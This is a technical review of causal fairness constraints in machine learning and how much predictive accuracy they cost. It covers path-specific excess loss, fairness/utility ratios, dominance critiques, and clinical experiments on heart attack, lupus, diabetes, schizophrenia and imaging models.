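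Chikahara and colleagues (2021) go further and constrain the probability that a person's decision would change if the attribute changed along the unfair pathways. A change in either direction counts, so opposite effects cannot cancel. Because nobody can observe both decisions for the same person, they estimate an upper bound on this probability from data and constrain that instead. Such bounds can be loose. If a classifier flags 10% of patients under either value of the attribute, then based on those rates alone, anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients could get a different decision.

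Developers who can run a classifier themselves do not need a bound on its direct effect. They can score each patient with both values of the attribute and penalize the average squared difference instead of the square of the average difference. For the company that favored young men and older women by 20 percentage points each, the average difference is zero, but the average squared difference is 0.04. Indirect pathways are harder because the comparison requires the record each patient would have had with the other value of the attribute, and estimating that record requires a causal model as detailed as Chiappa and Gillam's.

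## Calculating how much accuracy each pathway costs

Blocking a pathway usually makes a classifier less accurate, and the loss is far larger for some pathways than for others. The size of the loss can matter in law as well as in medicine. Plečko and Bareinboim note that in some rulings of the European Court of Justice, a large enough loss of accuracy has helped to justify a practice with unequal results.

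### Why a constraint has a price

A constraint can't lower the best attainable error on the same labels, because every predictor that satisfies it is also available to unconstrained training. For squared error or log loss, the best unconstrained predictor reproduces the effects found in the recorded outcome, so forcing any nonzero effect to zero must raise the error.

This reasoning applies to the best attainable error, not to every trained model. A flexible network fitted to too few patients can overfit, and a constraint may then improve its predictions for new patients by keeping the network simpler. The reasoning also fails if we train on one set of labels and measure accuracy on another.

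How much accuracy a model loses from restricting a pathway depends on what other information the pathway's variables contain. A sex field contains only the patient's sex, but a medical record also contains evidence of how ill the patient is, so a model that has to rely less on the record loses some of that evidence.

### Errors in the linear example

In the linear example, W = X + N and Y = X + 2W + e, where X has variance 0.25 and the noise terms N and e each have variance 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 3X + 2N + e. Each predictor below includes a constant, the intercept, that makes its average prediction equal the average outcome of 1.5.

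To find a predictor's mean squared error, subtract its prediction from Y and add up the variances of what remains. For the model refitted without X, this takes three steps:

1. The prediction is 0.4 + 2.2W, which equals 0.4 + 2.2X + 2.2N.
2. Subtracting it from Y leaves 0.8(X − 0.5) − 0.2N + e.
3. The variances are 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16, 0.04 and 1, which add up to 1.20.

The gap is the average prediction for people with X = 1 minus the average for people with X = 0.

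| Predictor | Prediction | What remains of Y | Mean squared error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | X + 2W | e | 1.00 | 3 |
| Refitted without X | 0.4 + 2.2W | 0.8(X − 0.5) − 0.2N + e | 1.20 | 2.2 |
| Direct effect removed, indirect kept at 2 | 0.5 + 2W | (X − 0.5) + e | 1.25 | 2 |
| Indirect effect removed, direct kept at 1 | 1 + X | 2(X − 0.5) + 2N + e | 6.00 | 1 |
| Residual predictor | 1.5 + 2(W − X) | 3(X − 0.5) + e | 3.25 | 0 |
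| Both effects removed, linear | 1.5 | 3(X − 0.5) + 2N + e | 7.25 | 0 |

The last two predictors both close the gap, but the residual predictor raises the error by 2.25 and the other by 6.25. The difference of 4 is the variance of 2N, the part of the record unrelated to X, which the residual predictor keeps. According to the formula of Zhou and colleagues, 2.25 is the smallest increase that counterfactual fairness allows. But the residual predictor's direct and indirect effects cancel but are not zero, so it fails a constraint that sets each of them to zero. A linear predictor a + bX + cW has a direct effect of b and an indirect effect of c, so the only linear predictor that satisfies this constraint is a constant.

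Removing only the direct effect reduces accuracy by 0.25, which is 4% of the reduction from removing both effects. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that separating acceptable pathways from unacceptable ones generally reduces the conflict between fairness and accuracy. It does so here because the indirect effect, whose removal lowers accuracy more, happens to be the acceptable one. Developers who accepted the direct effect and objected to the indirect one would avoid much less of the loss.

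The error of 7.25 does not carry over to non-linear models, which can bring both average effects to zero without ignoring the record. Among predictors of any form, the most accurate one with both effects at zero is:

- 1.5 + 2W for people with X = 0
- 2W − 1.66 + 1.16e^(0.5 − W) for people with X = 1 (here e is the constant 2.718)

Its mean squared error is only 4.41. The exponential term is large when W is low, which is uncommon among people with X = 1 but would be common if they had the records of people with X = 0. The term raises the average prediction for those hypothetical records just enough to bring both effects to zero. For about 15% of people with X = 1, it also makes the score rise as W falls, although the expected outcome always falls with W. The example suggests that part of the accuracy a flexible model keeps may come from treating some people strangely, but it doesn't prove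 that removing both effects makes a classifier useless.

### Excess loss and the order of removal

Plečko and Bareinboim define the price of a pathway by comparing two predictors. Let S be the set of effects that developers remove, and Ŷ_S the most accurate predictor in which those effects are zero and all others have the same size as in the recorded outcome. If S′ is the same set with one more effect added, the path-specific excess loss is:

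PSEL(S → S′) = E[L(Ŷ_S′, Y)] − E[L(Ŷ_S, Y)]

L is any measure of prediction error. The total excess loss is how much L increases when the direct, indirect and spurious effects are all removed.

The increase in error from removing an effect can depend on the order in which developers remove the effects. In the linear example, with linear predictors, removing the direct effect first raises the error from 1 to 1.25, an increase of 0.25, while removing it second raises the error from 6 to 7.25, an increase of 1.25. Removing the indirect effect adds 5 if it goes first and 6 if it goes second. Both removals make the model err in the same direction for people with X = 1, so removing both adds 1 more to the error than the sum of removing each alone, and this extra 1 can't be attributed to either effect in particular.

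Plečko and Bareinboim therefore average the accuracy loss from removing each effect over all the orders in which the effects can be removed. The average loss is (0.25 + 1.25) / 2 = 0.75 for the direct effect and (5 + 6) / 2 = 5.5 for the indirect effect, which add up to the total of 6.25. This average is a Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

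Three effects can be removed in six orders and require eight predictors, one for each combination of removed effects. Each predictor needs its own network and its own search for a penalty weight. The number of predictors doubles with each additional pathway, so measuring the accuracy lost by removing each of ten pathways would take 1,024.

To compare what developers gain with what they lose, Plečko and Bareinboim divide one average by another:

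causal fairness/utility ratio = average reduction in the group gap / average excess loss

(The original version of the ratio subtracts the old gap from the new one, so its sign depends on which group comes first.) In the linear example, the direct effect accounts for 1 point of the gap and the indirect effect for 2. The ratios are 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 and 2 / 5.5 = 0.36, so removing the direct effect reduces the gap by almost four times as much per unit of accuracy lost. If the predictors can be non-linear, removing the direct effect still reduces accuracy by 0.75, but removing the indirect effect reduces it by only 2.66, so the indirect effect's ratio rises to 2 / 2.66 = 0.75. The ratio therefore depends on both the pathway and the type of model.

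The paper also includes a worked linear example of this form, but its formulas omit the intercept and contain algebraic errors, so they do not reproduce these numbers.

The ratio is defined as 0 when the excess loss is 0, so a removal that narrowed the gap without adding any loss would look worthless. When the excess loss is close to 0, small errors in estimating it can change the ratio greatly.

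The ratio's numerator can also mislead, because it measures the gap between groups rather than discrimination. When the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, removing the direct effect can widen the gap and give that effect a bad ratio, even if it was clearly unfair. A good ratio also doesn't show that a pathway should be removed. Developers who removed only the pathways that add little accuracy would usually leave the influence of past medical decisions in place.

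### Prices in data on salaries, reoffending and credit

Plečko and Bareinboim's main analysis uses 2018 data from the US Census Bureau. They imagine a government that wants to set new employees' salaries by predicting them from those of existing employees. Gender is the protected attribute, and age, race and nationality are confounders. The mediators are marital and family status, education, and work information. They measure error as the root mean squared error of the logarithm of yearly salary.

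Removing the indirect effect reduced accuracy the most, and removing the direct or spurious effect reduced it less. Removing either the direct or the indirect effect substantially narrowed the gap between men and women, so removing the direct effect had the best ratio of gap reduction to accuracy loss. The imagined government chooses to remove only the direct effect. The result is plausible, because education and type of work contain a lot of information about salary apart from their connection with gender, while the gender field contains no information beyond gender itself.

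However, what counts as a loss here is debatable, because the labels are the salaries people actually received. If employers paid women less for the same work, a model without the direct effect is less accurate only in that it doesn't reproduce the underpayment.

In Plečko and Bareinboim's analysis of reoffending in Broward County, removing the indirect effect of race lowered AUROC by about 0.12 and narrowed the gap by 5 percentage points. Removing the spurious effect lowered AUROC by about 0.06 and narrowed the gap by 3 points, while removing the direct effect lowered AUROC by almost nothing. Removing all three effects would take a model that started with an AUROC of 0.70 down to about 0.52, barely better than guessing. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that removing the spurious effect offers the best trade-off, but its advantage is small. By the rounded figures, it narrows the gap by 0.50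 percentage points for each 0.01 of AUROC lost, compared with 0.42 for the indirect effect.

In data on credit card defaults, the direct and spurious effects of gender were already close to zero, and removing them did not clearly reduce accuracy. Removing the indirect effect lowered AUROC by about 0.05 and narrowed the gap by 1.5 points. The hypothetical bank keeps the indirect effect because it considers the pathway justified, since the mediators reflect how customers spend money. The loss of AUROC is only an additional reason to keep it.

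The ratio can be sensitive to the choice of causal graph. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) calculated it for the effect of gender on deaths among 299 patients with heart failure. They used two graphs, one drawn with a medical expert and one that an algorithm inferred from the data. Of the mediators in the expert's graph, only ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, remained a mediator in the algorithm's graph, and the others became confounders.

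The estimated direct effect changed from −6.9% with the expert's graph to +3.2% with the algorithm's, and the indirect effect from −4.5% to +5.0%. The ratio for the spurious effect went from positive to strongly negative. With the expert's graph, the standard deviations of the direct and indirect effects were above 39%, so a hospital could not base a decision on either set of numbers. Nagesh and colleagues recommend auditing the choice of algorithm. With so few patients, a hospital would do better not to calculate the ratio.

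### Why some studies find no trade-off

From their three datasets, Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. For causal constraints this is close to a mathematical certainty, since removing any effect that is present in the labels reduces accuracy to some degree. Their findings are useful mainly for showing how much the loss differs between pathways. Other researchers have reported a negligible trade-off or none at all, but they imposed a different constraint or measured accuracy on different labels.

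*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) examines four settings where there was not enough help for everyone who needed it. One was a program in Johnson County, Kansas, that could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of going to jail. The others were housing inspections in San Jose, support for students in El Salvador at risk of dropping out, and fundraising for US classrooms.

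They gave each group its own threshold, with the total number of places fixed, so that sensitivity would be equal and the program would reach the same share of the people in need in each group. Before the adjustment, sensitivity in Kansas was 40 to 100% higher for White people than for Black people, and afterwards it was about equal. Precision, the share of selected people who had the outcome, changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting. Weak models don't explain the small change in precision, because the Kansas model found more than four times as many people who would go to jail as random selection would have.

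Changing thresholds reduces accuracy only slightly because it affects only people near the cutoff, whose predicted risks are similar. Suppose a program replaces 20 of its 500 selected people with 20 others whose risks are 5 percentage points lower. On average, it would find one fewer person in need, and its precision would fall by 0.2 percentage points.

The risk model does not have to change. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) cites proofs that the best way to equalize selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates is to apply group-specific thresholds to the most accurate unconstrained predictions. It extends this result to programs where the goal is to remove only part of the gap.

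A perfect classifier has equal sensitivity for men and women, but it violates a causal constraint if sex affects the disease. As prediction improves, equalizing sensitivity therefore loses less accuracy, but removing a causal effect still loses some. Rodolfa and colleagues did not test causal constraints, so a hospital can't use their results to estimate how much accuracy it would lose by blocking a pathway.

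Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, also require equal sensitivity, but their argument is about the data used to measure accuracy. They suppose that the available data describe a disadvantaged group less clearly, which makes it harder to tell who has the outcome. In their example, an exam separates qualified from unqualified people. All scores have a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are:

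| | Unqualified | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 0 | 4 |
| Disadvantaged group | 1 | 4 |

If half of each group is qualified, the most accurate pass marks are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. The exam then fails 2.3% of qualified people in the advantaged group and 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the disadvantaged group's pass mark to 2 equalizes these rates, but 15.9% of unqualified people in that group then pass, and the group's overall error rate rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

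Now suppose that unqualified people in the disadvantaged group would have averaged 0 on an unbiased exam. For those scores, a pass mark of 2 is both fair and the most accurate choice. Dutta and colleagues prove that, in their setting, such ideal data always exist mathematically. Their proof doesn't show that a particular hospital's patients would have data like this if nobody had treated them unfairly, and more than one ideal dataset can fit the same facts.

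Their more practical result is that an additional measurement makes the outcome easier to predict in a group if, and only if, it adds information about the outcome that the existing data lack. If a second test averaged 1 for unqualified and 2 for qualified people in the disadvantaged group, that group's lowest possible error would fall from 6.7% to 5.7%. For a disease that is harder to recognize in women, a better test could therefore reduce the conflict on real data, without relying on imagined ideal data.

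Anthis and Veitch (2023) make a similar argument in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. Under conditions they consider plausible, the counterfactually fair predictor is the most accurate one for an unbiased population.

Suppose that in the linear example the whole difference between the groups is an artifact of bias, and a person's true outcome is 1.5 + 2N + e. Measured against the true outcomes, the residual predictor's error is 1 and the unconstrained model's is 3.25. Measured against the recorded outcomes, the two errors were reversed.

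Whether the trade-off is real therefore depends on the label. If the label is death, and men in the data did die more often, a classifier that ignores the difference will misestimate patients' risk. If the label is a diagnosis that doctors give too readily to one group, some of the measured loss in accuracy arises because the classifier no longer reproduces the doctors' mistakes. Hospitals rarely have the unbiased labels needed to tell these losses apart, so they should report the loss on recorded labels and explain which part of it, if any, they think is not real.

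### Fair decision rules that everyone would reject

A stronger criticism is that causal constraints can defeat their own purpose. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) study a college that can admit only a limited share of its applicants. Everyone involved values both graduates and diversity, but they disagree about how much diversity is worth. The value of admitting an applicant with data x is:

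u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to the target group, otherwise 0)

Each decision maker has their own λ, which is zero or more. One admission rule strongly dominates another if every decision maker prefers it, whatever their λ. In this example, the dominant rule produces more graduates and admits more students from the target group.

The theorem is that if a rule satisfies counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness or a causal version of equalized odds, another feasible rule almost always strongly dominates it. The proof relies on the fact that every undominated rule has a threshold for each group. A fairness constraint also restricts where those thresholds can be, and an undominated rule meets that restriction only by coincidence.

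Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants whose race affected their educational opportunities and, through them, their test scores. The only rule that satisfied counterfactual fairness was a lottery in which everyone had the same chance. The reason takes four steps:

1. Take the applicant with the highest chance of admission.
2. Fairness requires her chance to equal the average chance over all the test scores she might have had if her race were different.
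3. None of those chances can be higher than hers, so the average can equal hers only if all of them do.
4. If she might have had any score at all, everyone of the other race has the same chance as she does. Applying the requirement to the remaining applicants gives them that chance too.

A hospital example shows why a lottery is a poor choice, whether the goal is to help more patients or to include more women. Suppose a program has 100 places for 500 men and 500 women. In each group, 100 patients have a 50% chance of benefiting and 400 have a 5% chance. A lottery would help 14 people on average and give women about 50 places. Giving the places to 52 women and 48 men who each have a 50% chance of benefiting would help 50 people on average.

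The lottery result depends on an assumption about counterfactual records. If a different race would change everyone's score by the same amount, a rule whose thresholds differ by that amount is also fair. The linear example works this way, which is why the residual predictor can rank people by N and still be counterfactually fair. The result also doesn't apply to versions of path-specific fairness that compare averages within broader groups, although other rules usually still dominate the rules that satisfy those versions.

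The general theorem has assumptions too. Decision makers must agree on whom it is worthwhile to admit at all and on how to rank people within each group, and the values of u must vary continuously. With only a few yes-or-no inputs, many patients have exactly the same value, and a fair rule may not be dominated. "Almost always" refers to how common the exceptions are among all possible populations, not to how much better the alternative is. The alternative could be only very slightly better. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), a review that presents the same result, uses "typically" instead.

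One reply is that fairness may be worth having for its own sake. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) distinguishes people who regard a fairness constraint as a moral rule from those who regard it as a means to better results. The theorem is a serious problem for the second view. Someone who holds the first view can accept that fewer students will graduate if that keeps race from influencing decisions, just as courts exclude some reliable evidence because of how the police obtained it.

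Silva defends counterfactual fairness with arguments that bear on the theorem, though he does not discuss it. He points out that a prediction is not a decision, so a college can predict grades with a counterfactually fair model and then pursue other goals when it makes offers, such as admitting a minimum number of students from a particular background. He also objects to taking the outcome as given. If a business owner is more likely to default because her community is prejudiced against her, the bank's risk is real, but public funds could cover part of it so that she can still get a loan.

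Silva's second argument is less persuasive in medicine, because public money can cover the loss from a bad loan, but the harm of a heart attack can't be transferred from the patient to anyone else. When the outcome is serious and the label is reliable, a rule should be judged more by how many patients it helps than by whether its predictions satisfy a causal definition of fairness.

Hospitals can check for domination by comparing the constrained classifier with an unconstrained one that has a separate threshold for each group. They give both classifiers the same number of places and count how many patients in each group benefit. If more patients in every group benefit under the unconstrained classifier, the constraint is hard to justify as a way of helping patients. But separate thresholds carry the same legal risk as a race term in a score, so the unconstrained classifier may be harder to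 defend legally.

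## Accuracy lost in clinical experiments

Few researchers have tested causal fairness methods on data from real patients and measured the change in accuracy. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing clinical risk models, attributes this partly to the difficulty of enforcing counterfactual fairness when the causal graph behind health records is rarely known. Its experiments use synthetic patient records with proxies that the developers inserted. Most of the evidence from real patients comes from two studies, one at Stanford and one led from Columbia University.

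### Long stays and deaths at Stanford

The earliest test, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, used one hospital admission from each of 129,633 adults. All the admissions began in 2010 or later and lasted more than 24 hours. Just before midnight on the first night, the models predicted whether the patient would stay at least seven days (20.1% did) or die in the hospital (2.3% did), as two separate outcomes. Pfohl and colleagues ran separate experiments for race, sex and age, and tested the models on a tenth of the patients.

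The experiments compared an ordinary neural network with networks trained to give each patient and that patient's counterfactual version the same prediction whenever both would have the same outcome. A higher penalty weight enforces this more strictly. The table shows the AUROC.

| Outcome | Attribute | Ordinary model | Weight 0 | Weight 0.01 | Weight 1 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
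| Long stay | Race | 0.851 | 0.843 | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.843 |
| Long stay | Sex | 0.851 | 0.840 | 0.841 | 0.839 | 0.835 |
| Long stay | Age | 0.851 | 0.822 | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.835 |
| Death | Race | 0.893 | 0.859 | 0.856 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Death | Sex | 0.893 | 0.879 | 0.868 | 0.872 | 0.760 |
| Death | Age | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.810 |

The penalty hardly affected accuracy in predicting long stays. With race as the attribute, the AUROC fell from 0.851 to 0.843 without a penalty and was still 0.843 with the strongest one. For predicting deaths, it fell from 0.893 to 0.859 without a penalty and to 0.800 with a penalty weight of 1.

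The loss at weight 0 comes mainly from the set-up. The fair models predict from 128 numbers that an autoencoder infers, with some random noise, from the patient's record, so they lose any information the autoencoder leaves out. The weight-0 column doesn't isolate this loss, because in the race experiments those models also gave errors on each counterfactual patient ten times the weight of errors on the real one. In addition, for every penalty weight, Pfohl and colleagues kept the model with the smallest counterfactual differences instead of the most accurate one. The model for deaths with age as the attribute lost 0.024, which is the best available measure of the loss from the set-up because it is the only model in that column that learned from real patients' outcomes alone.

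How much of the loss is due to the penalty also depends on the measure of accuracy. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average, over all levels of sensitivity, of the share of flagged patients who die. For deaths, with race as the attribute, this area fell from 0.267 to 0.193 with the set-up alone and was 0.197 with a penalty of weight 1, so by this measure the set-up caused the whole loss.

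The predicted probabilities also became less accurate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better. The ordinary model for predicting deaths scored 0.0206. The five fair models with race as the protected attribute scored between 0.0228 and 0.0254, slightly worse than the score of about 0.0225 from giving every patient the hospital's average death rate of 2.3%.

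A light penalty gave a much better trade-off than a heavy one. At a weight of 0.01, the average squared difference between real and counterfactual scores for deaths was 80% smaller than without a penalty, and the AUROC was only 0.003 lower. When developers increase the weight until the difference is practically zero, most of the loss in accuracy comes from the last part of the reduction.

The losses also differed between groups. At weight 1, the AUROC for deaths was lower than the ordinary model's by 0.105 among White patients and 0.029 among Black patients. The figure for Black patients is very uncertain because the test set contained only about 520 of them, of whom about ten died.

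### Four diseases in hospital and insurance records

Kashyap and colleagues tested more methods on more diseases. For heart attacks, lupus and type 2 diabetes, they used Columbia's records and fitted a logistic regression to each patient's 768-number history, demographic data and frequency of visits. Columbia had too few patients for the schizophrenia analysis, so they took those patients from a database of Medicaid bills in 11 states and trained a transformer on 1,570 features. They then compared these baseline models with several alternatives:

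- a model without race or sex
- causally fair resampling
- penalties on the direct, indirect or spurious effect, or on all three
- greedy selection, which picks features that predict the outcome well but differ little between groups
- low-difference selection, which keeps only the features that differ least between groups

The effects are percentage-point differences in the share of patients flagged. In all four diseases, the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect, which confirms how to read the signs. A positive indirect effect means that men's records make them more likely to be flagged for heart attacks or lupus, and that Black patients' records make them more likely to be flagged for diabetes or schizophrenia.

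The direct effects need to be interpreted more cautiously than they are in the paper. A classifier that never receives a patient's sex has a direct effect of exactly zero, yet the estimates for the models without race or sex are 5.8 points for heart attack and −8.9 points for lupus (95% confidence interval −9.4 to −7.7). The likely cause is the researchers' feature selection for estimation, which can make part of the indirect effect count as direct. The total effect is safer for comparing models because it does not depend on which mediators the analyst keeps.

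### Heart attacks

| Model | AUROC | Total effect of being male | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded diagnoses | – | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Baseline | 0.812 | 22.6 | 7.3 | 15.3 |
| Without race or sex | 0.814 | 20.7 | 5.8 | 14.9 |
| Resampling | 0.808 | 11.4 | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| Greedy selection | 0.757 | 6.8 | −0.5 | 7.4 |
| Low-difference selection | 0.695 | 2.1 | −0.6 | 2.7 |
| Penalty on all effects | 0.663 | −0.3 | −3.2 | 2.9 |

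Resampling halved the total effect of sex with almost no loss of accuracy. Its AUROC of 0.808 (0.809 in the main text) is well within the baseline's confidence interval of 0.796 to 0.825. Leaving out race and sex did not reduce accuracy either, but it did little to reduce the disparity between men and women, since the model still flagged men far more often because of their records.

Kashyap and colleagues conclude that the direct effect can be removed without losing accuracy but that the indirect effect cannot. The total effects support a similar conclusion without relying on the doubtful split between direct and indirect effects. Removing the first half of the influence barely reduced accuracy, but removing most of the rest lowered the AUROC by 0.055 to 0.117.

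Such a loss could mean more missed heart attacks. If the scores of people with and without a heart attack follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the hospital accepts false alarms for 20% of the people without one, the baseline would catch about 66 of every 100 heart attacks, the greedy model about 56, and the low-difference model about 45.

The penalized models were even less accurate, with an AUROC between 0.663 and 0.674 whichever effect the penalty targeted. But these results are weak evidence of how much accuracy a model must lose to become fairer. Penalizing only the spurious effect lowered the AUROC by 0.139, even though that effect was just half a percentage point to begin with. Removing so small an effect can't require losing that much accuracy, so the training itself must have gone badly. Low-difference selection reached a higher AUROC than any of the penalized models,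 with a total effect of only 2.1 percentage points.

The models also differ in the accuracy of their probabilities, which AUROC does not measure. The study reports a calibration score for each model but does not define it. For heart attacks, the score is 0.387 for the baseline, 0.011 for resampling, and between 0.384 and 0.391 for nearly all the others. If it measures how far predicted risks are from actual ones, most of these models gave risks too inaccurate for clinicians to take literally. Resampling looks far better, but a model that ranked patients no better than chance also scored 0.011. A hospital would have to recalibrate the baseline before using its probabilities, whatever it decided about fairness.

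### Lupus

| Model | AUROC | Total effect of being male | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded diagnoses | – | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Baseline | 0.625 | −5.0 | −3.8 | −1.2 |
| Without race or sex | 0.726 | −7.9 | −8.9 | 1.0 |
| Resampling | 0.699 | −3.0 | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Low-difference selection | 0.680 | −1.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Penalty on all effects | 0.654 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Equalized odds penalty | 0.618 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
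| Greedy selection | 0.577 | −1.6 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

The baseline's AUROC of 0.625 appears only in the study's appendix. Four of the modified models in the table have a higher AUROC, including the one that penalizes all three effects. A constraint cannot improve the best attainable accuracy on the same labels, so the baseline was probably a poor fit. The confidence interval for its AUROC, from 0.565 to 0.678, suggests that few patients in the test set developed lupus.

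Whether the fairness penalty appears to lower accuracy depends on which model it is compared with. The model with a penalty on all effects scored 0.029 higher than the baseline but 0.072 lower than the model without race or sex. The intervals overlap in both comparisons, so the lupus results don't show whether removing the influence of sex reduces accuracy.

The main text also gives resampling's direct effect as −3.0 points, but the appendix lists −3.0 as the total effect and −2.2 as the direct effect.

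One result from Kashyap and colleagues goes against their conclusion that noncausal fairness methods could not keep reasonable accuracy. For lupus, training with a penalty for violating equalized odds nearly eliminated all the causal effects, with an AUROC only 0.007 below the baseline. In the other three diseases, the same penalty gave AUROCs between 0.431 and 0.492, which is worse than guessing. A model that gave everyone the same score would satisfy equalized odds and reach 0.5, so these low AUROCs are failures of training and not evidence about the criterion. The study's other noncausal method, which re-encodes the record to hide the attribute, gave AUROCs of 0.500 to 0.515.

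### Type 2 diabetes

| Model | AUROC | Total effect of being Black | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded diagnoses | – | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Baseline | 0.723 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Without race or sex | 0.722 | 9.6 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Resampling | 0.743 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Penalty on all effects | 0.689 | −0.2 | −1.1 | 0.9 |
| Greedy selection | 0.682 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 1.8 |
| Low-difference selection | 0.641 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

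Here the penalty on all three effects worked best. It brought the total effect of race close to zero, with an AUROC of 0.689. Kashyap and colleagues report this as a 7.3% drop from the study's best AUROC, 0.743, which was achieved with resampling. Compared with the baseline, which is also missing from the main text, the AUROC loss is 0.034 instead of 0.054.

The paper describes both effects as eliminated, but the evidence is much stronger for the indirect effect. Its confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 2.0 points, well below the baseline's 5.9. The interval for the direct effect runs from −2.9 to 3.5, which includes the baseline's 3.3, so the direct effect may not have changed.

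The direction of the indirect effect matters more for diabetes than for any of the other diseases. The researchers meant to correct an underestimate of Black patients' risk, but these patients' records raised their predicted risk, so removing the indirect effect leads the model to flag fewer of them. Consistent with this, being Black had a correlation of 0.023 with being flagged by the resampling model and −0.016 with being flagged by the penalized one. If Black patients do have more diabetes, the intervention lowered AUROC by 0.034 and moved their predictions in the wrong direction.

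### Schizophrenia

Adding the total and spurious effects gives the observed gap, which is how much more often the model flags Black patients than White patients.

| Model | AUROC | Total effect of being Black | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded diagnoses | – | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 | −1.6 | 1.9 |
| Baseline | 0.759 | 13.4 | 12.0 | 1.5 | −6.9 | 6.5 |
| Greedy selection | 0.758 | 3.5 | −0.4 | 4.0 | −6.3 | −2.8 |
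| Without race or sex | 0.756 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 3.7 | −6.6 | −1.4 |
| Penalty on direct effect | 0.752 | −2.9 | −0.2 | −2.7 | −8.2 | −11.1 |
| Penalty on all effects | 0.739 | 5.2 | −0.3 | 5.5 | −6.6 | −1.4 |
| Resampling | 0.732 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −1.0 | −6.1 | −6.3 |
| Low-difference selection | 0.698 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | −4.2 | −2.0 |

Greedy selection removed the direct effect of race with almost no loss of accuracy (an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.759). It also reduced the total effect to 3.5 points, the same as in the recorded diagnoses. Leaving out race and sex did almost as well. Removing the direct effect of race is the study's clearest success, and that effect is also the one with the strongest case for removal.

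Part of the direct influence seems to have shifted to the indirect path through the record. The indirect effect rose from 1.5 to 4.0 points under greedy selection and to 3.7 when the researchers left out race and sex, as proxy absorption would predict, although the intervals are wide. Penalizing the wrong effect did more harm. Penalizing only the indirect effect raised the direct effect from 12.0 to 17.7 points, and penalizing only the spurious effect raised it to 19.4. The AUROC was 0.755 in both cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the increase.

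The spurious effect was harder to remove. Low-difference selection reduced it from −6.9 to −4.2 points, but the AUROC fell by 0.061. The spurious effect comes from sex and from how often patients use different kinds of care, and visits help predict a diagnosis.

The last column shows that removing one influence can reverse a gap if another influence that had been offsetting it remains. The baseline flagged Black patients 6.5 points more often than White patients. By these estimates, all the modified models in the table flag Black patients less often than White patients, although doctors diagnosed Black patients slightly more often. Resampling removed nearly all of the causal effect of race, and the remaining gap of 6.3 points in the other direction comes from the confounders. If Black patients have fewer recorded visits because they have poorer access to care, the corrected model may miss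 people who need treatment.

### Imaging, readmission and childhood infections

Other recent clinical studies use causal language, but most don't constrain an estimated causal effect. *Fair Diagnosis* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2024) uses two large collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and lung cancer data from the Cancer Genome Atlas. Its method leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and adds a computed mask to each image. A second network predicts the patient's demographic group from the masked image and the true diagnosis, and the method adjusts the mask until those predictions fail.

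| Data | AUROC before | AUROC after | Gap in true positive rates before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.639 | 0.621 | 5.1 points | 2.0 points |
| CheXpert | 0.659 | 0.650 | 5.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Lung cancer | 0.986 | 0.982 | 3.6 points | 1.4 points |

The losses are small, but they don't come from blocking a causal pathway in the sense used for the four diseases. Tian and colleagues say they remove the attribute's direct effect, but the pathway they mean runs through the image, which makes the image a mediator and the effect indirect. They measure success by how much the prediction reveals about the attribute among patients with the same true diagnosis, where a value of zero means equalized odds. The chest X-ray models were also weak to begin with, so a stronger model might lose more or less accuracy.

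Lu and Xu (2026), in *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, report improving both fairness and accuracy in predicting which diabetes patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. They used records from 130 US hospitals between 1999 and 2008, training each model on one racial group, with added synthetic patients, and testing it on the others. On average across the 12 pairings of training and test groups, the AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.628, and the gap between groups in the share of patients flagged fell by about two thirds.

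The paper calls its method "causal-invariant", meaning that it looks for patterns that hold in both real and synthetic patients. The method neither estimates nor limits the effect of race on predictions, so its results don't show how much accuracy is lost by adding a causal constraint. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. The basic model trained on Asian patients was right for only 10 to 11% of non-Asian patients. That is roughly the share of patients in this dataset who return within 30 days, so the model apparently predicted that nearly everyone would return. Lu and Xu raised its accuracy to between 42 and 47%, but predicting that nobody would return would have been almost 90% accurate.

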